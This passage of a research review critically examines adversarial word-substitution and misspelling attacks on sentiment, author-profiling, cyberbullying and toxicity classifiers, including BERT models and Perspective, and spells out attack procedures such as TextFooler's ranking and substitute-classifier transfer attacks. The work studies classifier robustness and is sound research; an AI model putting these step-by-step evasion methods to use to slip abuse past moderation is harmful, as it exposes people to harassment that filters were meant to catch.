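*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) had already provided a more informative baseline. Its attack also swapped words with a genetic algorithm, but the only objective was the classifier's probability for the wrong label. A language model and limits on vector distance kept the substitutes plausible. The attack succeeded on 97% of IMDB reviews while changing at most 20% of the words. Mathai's team cite it but did not run it on their classifiers.

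Zang and colleagues ran it on both datasets, against another LSTM. It succeeded on 86.9% of IMDB reviews and 67.7% of SST sentences, well above Mathai's words-only averages. The conditions differed, because Zang's team used only texts of 10 to 100 words that the classifier had classified correctly. But the gap on IMDB is so large that Mathai's low rates there probably reflect a weak search more than robust classifiers.

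The results on the two datasets suggest this too. Zang and colleagues consider SST harder to attack because its sentences are short, and Alzantot's attack did worse on it than on IMDB. Mathai's attack, however, did much better on SST. A long review offers more words to change but also far more combinations to search. Twenty replaceable words with one substitute each allow over a million combinations, and the search starts from 64. Its overlap objective also works against making many swaps at once.

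Mathai and colleagues also tested whether their attack transfers among the three classifiers. Between 20% and 47% of the texts that misled one classifier also misled another, compared with 31% to 56% for DeepWordBug. They attribute DeepWordBug's higher rates to its misspellings, which become unknown words for any classifier. Their own transfer figures also come from the mode with typing errors, so the figures don't show how well word swaps transfer. Some of the transfer may be ordinary error. On SST, 41% of the texts aimed at the word-LSTM also misled the char-LSTM, but the char-LSTM misclassified 25% of SST sentences without any attack.

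### Similarity scores that the search had already optimised

Mathai and colleagues reported several automatic scores to show that the altered texts stayed close to the originals. Their search also optimized two of these scores, word overlap and InferSent similarity. Average word overlap was 0.747 on SST and 0.832 on IMDB, compared with 0.396 and 0.756 for DeepWordBug. The paper also reports a lower language-model loss than DeepWordBug's (5.94 compared with 7.83 on SST), but the method used that loss to help choose the final texts.

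High values for these scores show that the optimisation worked, but they are weak evidence that the texts are good because the texts were optimised for those same scores. The comparison is also uneven because DeepWordBug optimises none of the three.

The paper also reports METEOR and BLEU scores. The search did not use them as objectives, but its overlap objective favored unchanged words, which raise both scores. This limits what can be concluded from the METEOR comparison that Emmery and colleagues later made with their cyberbullying results.

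Mathai's team trained the sequence mutator on Wikipedia text and the test sets, which contain the sentences they then attacked. The classifiers were not trained on those sentences, so their errors are real. But the mutator was trained to reproduce them, so it may produce closer and more fluent variants of them than of a new message. An attacker could also train the mutator on their own messages, but would have to retrain it for each new batch.

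The GloVe mutator needed no such training, so its averages of 39.29% and 22.36% are the safer estimate for word swaps on unseen text. The sequence mutator did 11 percentage points better on SST and about 5 points better on IMDB, but the paper includes no test that separates the effect of the mutator's design from the effect of its training data.

Some of the published examples contain changes in meaning that the scores can miss. Most of the SST swaps are close synonyms, such as "burdensome" for "cumbersome", "outrageous" for "outlandish", and "tale" for "story". In the IMDB example, however, people who "struggle to comprehend" a shooting now "struggle to scavenge", and an experience that was "at times overwhelming" is now "surprising". The paper doesn't state which mutator produced these two swaps, but the sequence mutator is more likely because it proposes words that fit the sentence without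 checking whether they are synonyms.

*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) attacked misinformation classifiers using substitutes from a language model that fills in blanks. Human raters found that only 7% of the altered texts kept their meaning, while 63% had changed it and 30% were nonsense. This case is more extreme than Mathai's because the attack also deleted words and nearly all the rated texts were aimed at a classifier trained to resist attacks.

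### What the 34 participants judged

Mathai and colleagues also asked 34 students and researchers with a computer science background to compare originals with their altered versions. The participants saw random pairs and answered three kinds of question:

- Is each text positive or negative? In 94% of cases they gave both versions the same label.
- Do the two texts mean the same? In 85% of cases they said yes.
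- How natural and grammatical is each text, from 1 to 5? The altered texts averaged 3.2 and the originals 3.5.

The abstract reports the first result as showing that 94% of the time, users could not distinguish the original from the altered sample, but the participants never answered that question. Two reviews can be equally negative and still look very different, and the participants saw both together, so they could see every changed word. A test of whether people notice the attack would show them one text at a time and ask whether someone had altered it. Mathai's own figures also contradict the abstract, because participants found a difference in meaning in 15% of cases, and in those cases they had evidently told the two texts apart.

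The 94% figure has other limits even as a measure of sentiment. A participant who has just labelled the original may give a nearly identical text the same label without reading it closely. The paper reports 831 "data points" but not the number of pairs. If each pair produced three answers, there were only 277 pairs. The paper also doesn't split the results by dataset or mode, so readers can't tell how often word swaps alone kept the label.

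Other studies of genetic word swaps report different rates of preserved sentiment. Alzantot and colleagues showed 20 volunteers 100 altered IMDB reviews without the originals, and 92.3% of the volunteers' answers matched the original sentiment. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested a faster variant of the same attack on IMDB, and 86% of its successful adversarial texts kept their sentiment.

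The results on short sentences were worse. For each attack they tested, Zang and colleagues had raters label 200 altered SST sentences. For Alzantot's attack, the raters gave the original label to 65.5% of the sentences that had misled the LSTM and 74.5% of those that had misled BERT, a newer language model. Raters gave the original label to 90% of unaltered sentences, so the attack accounts for only part of the disagreement.

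Mathai et al.'s human study is still useful. Together with the success rates, it shows that small edits could change the labels assigned by three sentiment classifiers, and that readers who saw both versions mostly agreed on the sentiment. It doesn't show that the edits go unnoticed, or that this search is better than other ways of choosing word swaps.

### Why agreement on sentiment does not carry over to abuse

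A film review usually expresses its verdict several times, so replacing one word may not change it. Mozes and colleagues give an example in which TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", and the classifier switched to positive. Human raters, who saw the whole review, still gave it an average of 1.0 on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), because the rest of the review was scathing.

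Abusive messages often depend on a single insult. If that insult is "moron", a swap that removes it may remove all the abuse. In this respect, abusive comments are closer to SST sentences than to IMDB reviews, so the lower agreement in Zang's study is the more relevant warning.

A message can also stay negative after it stops being abusive. If "beginner" replaces "moron", the parking message still criticises the driver, so every rater could call it negative, like the original. Raters could therefore agree on the sentiment of every altered message in a study even if the attack had removed the abuse from all of them.

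Mathai's search could run on an abuse classifier without redesign, since its first objective works with any score. But like the typical attack, it would probably favour swaps that remove the insult. The overlap objective penalises these swaps no more than any others, so only the InferSent similarity could discourage them. Mathai and colleagues never tested whether that similarity falls when an insult disappears.

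## Emmery et al. (2021, 2022): from author profiling to cyberbullying

Mathai's team needed the target classifier's probability for every candidate text. Someone posting under a pseudonym rarely has that, and may not know which model will classify their posts or what data it was trained on. In *Adversarial Stylometry in the Wild*, Emmery, Kádár and Chrupała (2021) tested word swaps under these conditions. The target classifiers predicted from tweets whether the author was male or female, and the researchers wanted to help authors protect their privacy. In 2022, the three researchers and Walter Daelemans applied a version of the method to bullying messages.

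Emmery's doctoral thesis, *User-Centered Security in Natural Language Processing* (2023), collects both studies and presents them as security research for individual internet users rather than for companies. The attacker is the user who needs protection in the gender study, but the bully in the cyberbullying study.

### How TextFooler chooses its words

Both studies build on TextFooler, the attack from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019). TextFooler ranks words by an omission score with one addition. If deleting the word *w* from the text X changes the prediction from the correct label Y to another label Z, the rise in Z's score also counts:

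*I*(*w*) = [*F*_Y(X) − *F*_Y(X without *w*)] + [*F*_Z(X without *w*) − *F*_Z(X)]

In the parking example, deleting "moron" lowers the score for "abusive" from 0.86 to 0.15 and raises the score for "not abusive" from 0.14 to 0.85. Both differences are 0.71, so the importance is 1.42. A word whose deletion leaves the verdict unchanged gets only the first difference, which pushes the decisive words to the top of the list. The attack then proceeds as follows:

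1. Drop stop words such as "the" and "when", and take the remaining words in order of importance.
2. Look up the word's 50 nearest neighbours among the counter-fitted vectors that Mathai's team later used too, and keep those with a cosine similarity above 0.7.
3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the text and compare the result with the original text, using a model that turns whole sentences into vectors. Discard candidates below a set similarity.
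5. Query the target. If any candidate changes the prediction, use the one with the highest sentence similarity and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the target's confidence most, and go on to the next word.

Similarity sets a minimum in step four, but in step five it only decides between candidates that already mislead the target.

TextFooler cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier on one-sentence film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words. When people labelled reviews altered to mislead a different classifier, their labels matched those given to the originals in 92% of cases. Later tests were less favourable. *AdvExpander* (2020) found that crowd workers gave the correct label to only 71.5% of question pairs altered by TextFooler. The errors came mostly from poor synonyms, such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer".

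TextFooler's changes also transfer badly. Other classifiers still correctly labelled 75% to 90% of the altered film reviews that had misled one classifier. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), a comparison of several attacks, rated TextFooler the best overall but found that its examples transferred worst. As published, TextFooler is therefore of little use to an attacker who can't query the target classifier.

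### A substitute classifier for an unknown target

Emmery and colleagues replaced the target with a substitute classifier that the author can train on an ordinary computer. They used logistic regression on single words and word pairs. The attack ranks words by their omission scores on the substitute and stops when the substitute changes its prediction. Only then does the finished text go to the real target, as a test. (The paper prints the second difference in the importance formula with the opposite sign. With two labels the differences would cancel out and "moron" would score zero, so this is probably a misprint.)

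They compared three ways of finding replacements:

- Word vectors, as in TextFooler.
- Masked BERT. The language model sees the text with the word hidden and guesses what belongs there. It doesn't know the original word, so its guesses fit the sentence but may mean something else. Each swap also becomes part of the context for the next guess, so errors can build up.
- BERT with dropout. The model sees the original word, but with a random part of its vector set to zero. The idea is that enough information remains to steer the guesses towards synonyms.

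Candidates could then pass through TextFooler's part-of-speech and sentence-similarity checks, or skip them. For the two BERT methods, a similarity score ranked the candidates:

similarity = Σ *a*ᵢ × cos( *h*(Dᵢ), *h*(D′ᵢ) )

Here *h*(Dᵢ) is BERT's vector for the *i*-th word of the original text, and *h*(D′ᵢ) is its vector for the word in the same place in the altered text. The weight *a*ᵢ is the average attention BERT computes between the *i*-th word and the swapped one. A replacement scores well if its vector in context is similar to the original word's and it hardly changes the vectors of the words with the largest weights.

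All target models were trained on one set of Twitter profiles that crowd workers had labelled for gender. The substitute model was trained on the same set, on a weakly labelled set, or on a hate speech corpus with added gender labels. The weakly labelled set contained accounts whose owners had stated their gender, and it took less than a day to collect. The study used the hate speech corpus only for its gender labels, so it did not test a hate speech classifier.

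The table gives the target's accuracy in percent on 200 documents of up to 100 tweets each. Always guessing "male" would score 55%. The "different model" is N-GrAM, which also uses sequences of six characters.

| Attack | Same data, same model type | Weakly labelled data, same model type | Weakly labelled data, different model | Hate speech corpus, different model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5 | 88.5 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
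| Look-alike digits for letters | 71.5 | 77.5 | 83.5 | 85.0 |
| Word vectors, no checks | 0.0 | 35.5 | 67.0 | 85.5 |
| Masked BERT, no checks | 0.0 | 12.0 | 42.0 | 79.0 |
| BERT with dropout, no checks | 0.0 | 17.5 | 43.0 | 77.5 |
| Word vectors, with checks | 37.5 | 78.0 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
| Masked BERT, with checks | 38.0 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 88.0 |
| BERT with dropout, with checks | 43.5 | 75.5 | 89.0 | 88.5 |

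The abstract reports high transferability, with accuracy below chance. With both the data and the model unknown, this holds for the two BERT methods when the substitute was trained on the weakly labelled tweets. It doesn't hold when the substitute was trained on the hate speech corpus. That substitute was much poorer, classifying only 62% of the target's test documents correctly, compared with 89% for the one trained on the tweets.

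It also doesn't hold for any method that used the checks. For the two BERT methods in the third column, the checks raised the target's accuracy from 42% and 43% to 89%, only five points below its accuracy without an attack. Replacing letters with digits lowered accuracy more than either method did with the checks. Emmery and colleagues consider the checks too restrictive, and they may be right, since sentence encoders can reject good paraphrases. But the strong transfer results come from text that no part-of-speech or sentence-similarity filter had screened.

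### Six raters look for altered tweets

The human study tested whether readers notice the swaps. Six people took part, three for each of the two substitute models trained on other data. Each judged 80 passages of at least 15 words: 20 originals and three altered versions of each. Participants said whether someone had artificially changed the passage and, if so, named one suspicious word.

| Share of altered passages | Word vectors | Masked BERT | BERT with dropout |
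|---|---|---|---|
| Spotted, hate speech corpus | .967 | .633 | .783 |
| Spotted, weakly labelled data | .950 | .617 | .633 |
| Right word named, hate speech corpus | .950 | .583 | .700 |
| Right word named, weakly labelled data | .867 | .433 | .433 |

The word-vector version, which the paper calls TextFooler, had the highest METEOR and BERTScore values but was by far the easiest to spot. It scored higher partly because it changed fewer words, although the differences in score were minor with the weakly labelled data. Emmery and colleagues attribute its high detection rate to spelling and grammar errors. However, the raters saw output made without the two checks, one of which is meant to prevent such errors, so the result is weak evidence about TextFooler as published.

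Raters often noticed even the best attacks. They suspected 62% of the passages altered by masked BERT in the better setting, and wrongly suspected about 11% of the originals. The true gap may be smaller or larger, because raters always saw the originals last, after three altered versions of each.

The study also shows that whether raters noticed a substitution had little to do with how well it preserved the meaning. Masked BERT changed the sentence "i need another job asap" in one tweet to "i need another guy man", and all three raters took the passage for an original. The word-vector version, "i should another labour asap", is closer in meaning, but all three recognized it as altered.

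Emmery and colleagues did not ask raters to judge meaning because they considered the tweets too noisy and the documents too long. They also used a keyword list to exclude obvious profanity, to spare raters from reading very toxic text. As in the study of A4NT, this removed most of the language that matters for abuse classification.

### From tweets to bullying messages

The cyberbullying study addresses the problem that insults change faster than training data. Emmery and colleagues give "karen" and "simp" as examples of recent additions. A classifier that relies on particular words would miss new ones, whether people chose them to evade moderation or the language had simply changed. To their knowledge, no one had tested cyberbullying classifiers for this weakness.

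They used six English corpora:

| Corpus | Bullying | Other | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask.fm | 5,001 | 89,404 | 12 |
| MySpace | 426 | 1,627 | 391 |
| Twitter I | 237 | 5,258 | 14 |
| Twitter II | 281 | 4,654 | 18 |
| YouTube | 417 | 3,045 | 239 |
| Formspring | 1,025 | 11,742 | 27 |

Formspring was used only to train the substitute. The other five were merged to train and test the target classifiers. Ask.fm supplies nearly four fifths of their bullying messages, so the results mostly describe short messages on one question-and-answer site. The bullying label on Ask.fm also covers replies by victims defending themselves and by people helping them, so some "bullying" messages may not have been abusive even before anyone altered them.

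There were two target classifiers, a fine-tuned BERT model and a support vector machine, a simpler model that here only registers which words and short phrases occur. The procedure for altering a message was as follows:

1. Choose the words. The usual substitute was naive Bayes, a simple word-counting classifier. Every word with an omission score of at least 0.005 became a target word, which gave one to three per message on average. In some runs, a BERT model trained on Jigsaw's toxicity data chose the words instead.
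2. Propose replacements with one of several language models. These were masked BERT, BERT with dropout, a version of BERT trained on toxic text, and BART, another model that can fill in blanks.
3. Remove single characters, word fragments, duplicates, and plural or capitalised forms of the original word.
4. Replace all the target words at once, starting with the best candidates, and repeat with the next best until there are five variants or no candidates left.

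The procedure keeps every variant, whereas the search in the gender study stopped once a swap made the substitute model misclassify the text. The new procedure is therefore not strictly an adversarial attack. Emmery and colleagues argue that this design is realistic because someone trying to evade moderation has no direct access to the model.

Emmery et al. also lowered the dropout probability, the chance that each number in the word's vector is set to zero, from 0.3 in the gender study to 0.2 in the later paper. The later paper reports that values around 0.3 often fail to produce synonyms, so some of the earlier method's success at misleading classifiers may have come from words that were not synonyms.

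Rare insults such as "dweeb" are harder to replace because BERT has no entry for them. It splits "dweeb" into three fragments, so there is no single vector to blur. Emmery and colleagues merge the fragments and set the whole vector to zero. BERT then predicts the replacement from context alone, as masked BERT does. In their published example, the replacements for "dweeb" include "baby", "teenager", "dog" and "idiot". All four fit the sentence, but only "idiot" is close to a synonym.

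### How far detection fell

On the test messages, the BERT and BART substitutions lowered the F1 score from 0.614 to between 0.436 and 0.520, and the true positive rate from 0.537 to between 0.362 and 0.444. The substitutions changed only the messages that contained bullying.

Detection was poor even before the substitutions, with 46% of the bullying messages missed. The substitutions lowered the true positive rate by 9 to 18 percentage points, or 17% to 33% of its original value. This is a far smaller drop than TextFooler achieves on film reviews, but TextFooler keeps searching until the target classifier's prediction changes. A drop of this size from substitutions that weren't selected for their effect on the target shows that the predictions depended heavily on a few particular words.

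The figures describe the average variant, so a bully who tries several could do better. Suppose each variant of a detected message has a one-in-four chance of getting through. If the chances were independent, at least one of five variants would get through 76% of the time. They are not independent, because all five variants replace the same words, so the true figure is probably lower, but it could still be well above 25%.

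### Missed abuse or lost abuse

Part of the drop may come from correct classifications. Emmery et al. warn that substituting a word can remove the abuse from a message, and the classifier is then right not to flag it.

The problem is clearest in one of their baselines, which used GPT-2, an early text generator, to continue bullying messages. These continuations were harder for the classifiers to detect than any other altered text. Emmery and colleagues say this is to be expected because the output is not always toxic. When the output isn't toxic, a classifier's failure to flag it doesn't count as a successful attack.

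Word swaps keep more of the original, but the published examples vary in how much of the abuse survives. One message calls someone a "dweeb" and "stupid" and ends with an obscene dismissal. Its variants include "You are a silly baby and silly af", followed by "Go screw yourself", which is milder but still rude. In another example, the target word is a vulgar insult for a woman, and the candidates include "chick" and "woman". Substituting "woman" removes that insult, so any remaining abuse has to come from the rest of the sentence.

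To find out how often this happened, Emmery and colleagues calculated METEOR and BERTScore values and inspected some of the output. They did not ask independent raters whether the altered messages were still bullying, or whether they meant the same as the originals. Without knowing whether the messages were still bullying, we can't tell how much of the drop counts as error.

### Retraining on altered messages

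Emmery and colleagues also used the variants as training data. Adding nearly five variants per message increased the number of bullying messages in the training set from 4,789 to 28,148. They trained BERT first on the original data and then briefly on originals and variants together, because mixing the two from the start had not helped. They then tested each retrained classifier on variants from the language model that had generated its training variants and on variants from other models.

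Retraining made the classifiers better at detecting altered messages but slightly worse on ordinary text. Two existing methods worked less well: the GPT-2 continuations, and a method that combined dictionary synonyms with random insertions, swaps and deletions.

Part of the gain may come from the higher share of bullying in the training data rather than from better recognition of varied wording. The number of ordinary messages stayed at 72,243, so that share rose from 6% to 28%. A classifier trained on this mix will flag more messages of every kind. That alone would raise the true positive rate, and the extra false alarms could explain the loss on ordinary text. A control with extra copies of the unaltered bullying messages would separate the two effects.

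As in the test set, every variant in the training data kept the label "bullying", so any swap that removed the abuse trained the classifier to flag a harmless sentence. Flagging such a sentence among the altered test messages would count as a correct detection.

Retraining also faced an easier test than a real defence would, because the variants were not adapted to the new classifier. *Is BERT Really Robust?* reports a harder test, in which TextFooler attacked BERT again after BERT had been retrained on TextFooler's examples. The new attack still reduced accuracy on film reviews to 18.7%, compared with 11.5% before retraining, though it had to change 21.0% of the words instead of 16.7%.

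### How a score from blog posts became a yardstick for bullying

Neither study collected ratings of meaning, so both relied on comparisons with earlier METEOR scores. Shetty and colleagues' preferred version of A4NT had scored 0.69 when hiding bloggers' age and 0.79 when hiding their gender. In the gender study, Emmery et al. (2021) quoted this range and called their own scores comparable. In the cyberbullying study, Emmery et al. (2022) compared their scores with those of A4NT and Mathai's attack on film reviews.

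The studies differed in the texts they scored and the version of METEOR they used. Shetty's team scored single sentences from blogs, with a version that also credits paraphrases. The gender study scored batches of up to 100 tweets and the cyberbullying study scored mostly short messages, both with a version that matches only single words.

The range was also selective. The same version of A4NT scored only 0.29 on political speeches, and a network trained merely to copy its input scored 0.77 and 0.78 on blogs. Similarly, Emmery and colleagues warn that METEOR rises the more often an attack changes nothing.

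For short messages, the number of swaps largely determines the score. When two texts have the same length and matching words stay in order, METEOR with its usual settings comes to:

METEOR = (*m* / *n*) × [1 − 0.5 × (*c* / *m*)³]

Here *n* is the number of words, *m* is the number that match, and *c* is the number of unbroken runs they form. The average Ask.fm message has 12 tokens. Replacing one word in the middle with one that METEOR doesn't recognise as a synonym gives a score of 0.91. Two such changes give 0.82, and three spread through the message give 0.72. The cyberbullying procedure replaces one to three words per message on average, so a typical short message would score within or above the range from 0.69 to 0.79 whatever the new words meant. Changing "moron" to "beginner" in the eight-word parking message gives 0.86.

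The comparison can therefore show that the altered bullying messages kept about as much of their wording as the earlier texts did. Even a perfect match would be little evidence that the messages kept their meaning, because Gröndahl and Asokan checked A4NT's changes by hand and found that they rarely preserved meaning.

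## Substitution attacks on toxicity and offensive-language classifiers

The cyberbullying study changed words without checking whether the changes affected a target classifier's output. Other researchers have searched for changes that mislead classifiers of toxicity, hate speech and offensive language. The earliest of these attacks altered the spelling of abusive words, and later ones replaced the words.

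### Spelling attacks on Perspective

In 2017 Perspective had a demonstration page where anyone could type in a phrase and see its toxicity score. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine toxic phrases from this page and misspelled the insults or broke them up with punctuation or spaces. The phrases scored between 0.79 and 0.91 before these changes and between 0.02 and 0.20 after them. No raters checked the altered phrases, but this matters little because the insults were still easy to recognise.

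In a second test, Hosseini and colleagues added "not" to the same phrases. "They are not stupid and ignorant with no class" scored 0.84, against 0.91 without "not". The score evidently depended on the insulting words and hardly at all on whether they were negated.

These scores are out of date. Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, ran the misspelled phrases through Perspective again and report that they received high toxicity scores, but give no figures. The paper's newest references date from 2019, so the retest was probably done around then. Perspective is still in service, but Jigsaw will close it on December 31, 2026.

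Perspective was still vulnerable to misspelling, despite the high scores for nine well-known phrases. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) tested it against DeepWordBug, the automated misspelling attack that Mathai's team had used as a baseline. The attack succeeded on 72% to 79% of hateful messages, depending on the sample.

Kahu and Ahuja also tested their own spelling and spacing changes. They report that their best attack evaded detection for 86.8% of hateful tweets, but this includes about 7% for which Perspective returned no score. A site could hold such messages for a moderator. To check the meaning, they showed examples to fellow students during a class presentation, and the students all agreed that the sentences were still hateful.

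Gröndahl and colleagues (2018) tried adding typos, changing the spaces between words, and adding a friendly word. Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022) repeated some of these attacks in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*. The most effective combination lowered the true positive rate of one classifier by 64 percentage points and Perspective's by 38. Against two classifiers that split run-together words before classifying the text, the drops were 0 and 14 points. When Rusert's team gave the same ability to the classifier that had dropped 64 points, its drop shrank to 33. A filter that turned look-alike characters back into ordinary letters reduced the average drop from a look-alike character attack from 37 points to 7. Filters like these don't help against correctly spelled substitutes.

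### Rusert et al. (2022): substitutes learned from deleted tweets

Rusert and colleagues begin with a problem that ordinary synonym attacks have with offensive language. The synonyms tend to be less offensive, so the message loses part of its meaning. They looked instead for words that people use offensively but that classifiers haven't learned to recognise. Their attack works as follows:

1. Collect 13 million deleted tweets and discard those that existing classifiers flag as offensive. The remaining 8.5 million should include tweets that users or moderators found offensive and classifiers missed. (Some were no doubt deleted for other reasons, as the researchers acknowledge.)
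2. Continue training a set of Twitter word vectors on these tweets, so that unfamiliar offensive words move closer to familiar ones.
3. Rank the words of a message by their omission scores on a substitute classifier.
4. Try the 20 nearest neighbours of the top word in order, and stop at the first that makes the substitute label the message inoffensive. If none does, keep the one that lowers the score most and go on to the next word.

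The extra training changed the vectors as intended. For 59 offensive words, the first neighbour that evaded Perspective had an average rank of 3, compared with 11 in the original vectors.

The attack relies only on closeness in the vector space to preserve meaning. It sets no minimum similarity, doesn't check the part of speech, and never compares the whole sentence with the original. It does require unfamiliar words to occur in tweets by at least three authors, but this filter removes gibberish and doesn't stop substitutions that change the meaning.

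The attacker can query the substitute but not the target, so this is a transfer attack. Rusert's team used five classifiers: two BERT models and an ensemble of three networks, all from a 2019 competition, plus Perspective and a list of offensive words. Each classifier except the word list served in turn as the substitute, with the others as targets. The test data came from OLID, the competition's dataset (240 offensive tweets), and SOLID, its larger successor (3,002).

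The table shows the percentage of offensive tweets that each target detected. The ranges cover the different substitutes, all with the newly trained vectors and words ranked by omission score.

| Target | OLID, before | OLID, after | SOLID, before | SOLID, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NULI (BERT) | 61 | 22–43 | 96 | 42–63 |
| vradivchev (BERT) | 69 | 23–40 | 93 | 24–55 |
| MIDAS (three networks) | 66 | 36–38 | 99 | 54–57 |
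| Perspective, threshold 0.5 | 68 | 37–45 | 97 | 47–58 |
| Word list | 54 | 35–41 | 82 | 33–48 |

The competition systems were built for the same task and data, which probably made it easier for attacks to transfer between them. Perspective is a better test of an unknown target, and it still missed between a third and a half of the tweets it had caught before. The size of the drop also depends on which substitute the attacker happens to use. NULI's rate fell by 39 points with one substitute and by 18 with another.

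Ordinary word vectors were enough to produce most of the attack's effect. On OLID, the special vectors increased the average drop for NULI from 22 to 26 points, but reduced it for MIDAS from 32 to 29 and for Perspective from 29 to 27. With only 240 offensive tweets, differences of this size may be due to chance.

### The claim of a 50% drop with meaning preserved

According to the abstract, the attacks can lower accuracy "by more than 50%" while preserving readability and meaning. "Accuracy" here is the true positive rate, and the 50% is relative to the rate before the attack. The largest drop on OLID, from 69% to 23%, is 46 percentage points, or two thirds of the original rate.

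Such drops were the exception. Rusert's team report 64 combinations of substitute, target and attack variant on OLID, and the target lost more than half of its original rate in only 10. Nine of those involved vradivchev, which has less context because it removes common words such as "the" before classifying a tweet. On SOLID, the drop exceeded half in 6 of 16 combinations. Drops this large show what the attack can do to a weak target with a well-chosen substitute.

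The evidence for readability and meaning comes from 50 altered SOLID tweets. Three crowd workers rated how easy each altered tweet was to read, and other workers rated the originals. By majority vote, 70% of the altered tweets and 74% of the originals were easy to read, so the claim about readability is well supported.

Three more workers saw each altered tweet next to its original and answered whether it conveyed the same meaning. The majority answer was yes for 31 tweets, partially for 17 and no for 2. The meaning was therefore preserved in 62% of the tweets, though with only 50 tweets the true share could be anywhere from about 48% to 74%. The paper also reports a figure of 96%, which includes partial matches. Rusert and colleagues do not report how often the workers agreed with one another.

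They also don't report which of the 50 tweets had misled a target. The tweets that evaded detection may have lost more of their meaning than the rest, since removing the offence is one way to evade detection. The drop of more than 50% and the 62% therefore can't be combined to give the rate of attacks that succeeded and preserved the tweet's meaning.

The workers did not judge whether the altered tweets were still offensive, and the published examples suggest that those judgments would have differed from their judgments about meaning. In one tweet that the majority considered equivalent, the attack changed an accusation of rape into an equally hostile accusation of child abuse. In another, it replaced "disrespectful" with the milder "inconsiderate". In a tweet rated partially equivalent, it changed "shameless pig" to "self-promotion baboon", which is nonsense as a paraphrase, but most people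 would still take it as an insult.

Several substitutes were also misspellings, including a common swear word with one letter changed. Rusert and colleagues argue that these differ from ordinary typos because they come from real tweets. That makes them more natural, but a filter could still map many of them back to the original word. The paper doesn't separate the drop caused by misspellings from the drop caused by different words, and it doesn't report testing the attack against a spell checker.

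A replication on Reddit comments produced drops of 25 to 42 points. Its positive examples were comments that moderators had removed for any reason. One of the successful changes misspelled "trump", which suggests that the classifier had learned to associate a political topic with removal. The replication is therefore weaker evidence about offensive language than the results on tweets.

### ToxicTrap (2023): searching on the target itself

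*Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov and colleagues at Amazon Web Services, 2023) presented ToxicTrap. The attacker submits each candidate directly to the target classifier instead of a substitute and sees the target's scores, which makes the search much more powerful than a transfer attack.

They trained three target classifiers. Two used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and were trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. One classified comments as toxic or benign, and the other assigned separate labels such as insult, threat and obscenity. The third was a BERT model that classified tweets as hateful, offensive or benign.

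Against the classifier with separate labels, ToxicTrap counts a success only if the message is labelled benign and every toxic label is off. To guide the search towards this point, it maximises

goal = *s*(benign) + Σ [1 − *s*(*t*)]

where *s* is the classifier's score for a label and the sum runs over all toxic labels *t*. Suppose a message scores 0.10 for benign, 0.90 for insult and 0.60 for obscenity. The goal is 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.60. If a swap changes the scores to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.70, the goal rises to 1.40. The insult label is now off, but with a threshold of 0.5 the obscenity label is still on, so the search continues. Under this rule, a message that merely moves from one abuse category to another doesn't count.

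ToxicTrap replaces one word at a time, in order of importance. In the recommended version, candidates include the word's 20 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors and various character changes. Three constraints are meant to protect the meaning:

- The attack may change at most 10% of the words.
- The new word must be the same part of speech.
- The new text must reach a similarity of 0.84 with the original, according to a model that turns sentences into vectors.

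On the tweets, however, the attack changed about 19% of the words on average. The paper doesn't explain how this fits the 10% limit. Many tweets are so short that one word is more than 10% of the text, so the limit may have been rounded up to a whole number of words.

The attack targeted only toxic messages that the classifier had flagged. The table gives the success rates in percent, first with character changes allowed and then with word substitution alone.

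| Classifier | Words and characters | Words only, 20 neighbours | Words only, 5 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, one verdict | 99.3 | 96.8 | 86.0 |
| Wikipedia, several labels | 98.8 | 95.9 | 84.3 |
| Tweets | 72.2 | 66.7 | 33.7 |

The abstract's "over 98%" comes from the version with character changes, but changing words alone worked almost as well on Wikipedia comments. The first classifier detected about 60% of the toxic comments before the attack, and a success rate of 96.8% would reduce that to about 2%. On the tweets, detection would fall from 97% to about 32%. An attack needed only about 40 to 50 queries per message.

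The results also depend heavily on how many neighbours the attacker may try. On tweets, raising the limit from 5 to 20 doubled the success rate. More distant neighbours are less likely to be synonyms, so some of the extra successes may be messages that lost their original meaning.

Bespalov and colleagues describe the altered texts as toxic, but they ran no human study to check this. Some of their examples stayed toxic and others did not. Replacing "idiot" with a cruder insult in "The village idiot" made the phrase more offensive, but its toxicity score fell from 0.93 to almost zero. In other examples, a version of the attack that takes candidate words from a language model replaced slurs with "wolf", "child" and "members". The researchers themselves remark that two of this version's outputs were not toxic. Such outputs still count towards its 65% success rate on tweets.

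Words with two senses cause a different error. One slur for lesbians is also a word for a sea wall, and two related attacks in the same paper replaced it with "levee" and "embankment". Both are synonyms for the wrong sense, and a part-of-speech check can't catch the error because all three words are nouns. The altered message was still abusive because it contained several other insults, but it no longer clearly attacked a protected group.

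Some of the original tweets were hardly abusive, including a complaint about a band's "shitty arena tour" and a call for more queer women among the Templars. When the attack changes "shitty" to "lousy" and the classifier drops its label, the new result may well correct a mistake. A human study would therefore need to include the original tweets as well as the altered ones.

### What adversarial training gained and cost

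Bespalov and colleagues also tested adversarial training as a defence. They added altered messages to the training data with their original toxic labels, retrained the classifier, and ran the attack again on it. The attack could therefore adapt to the retrained classifier, unlike in the cyberbullying study.

The experiments on tweets compared training on examples from ToxicTrap with training on examples from five other attacks. F1 here is the average over the labels, measured on unaltered text.

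| Classifier and training | Attack success before, % | Attack success after, % | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, one verdict, ToxicTrap | 99.3 | 60.3 | 0.823 | 0.823 |
| Wikipedia, several labels, ToxicTrap | 98.8 | 71.7 | 0.587 | 0.594 |
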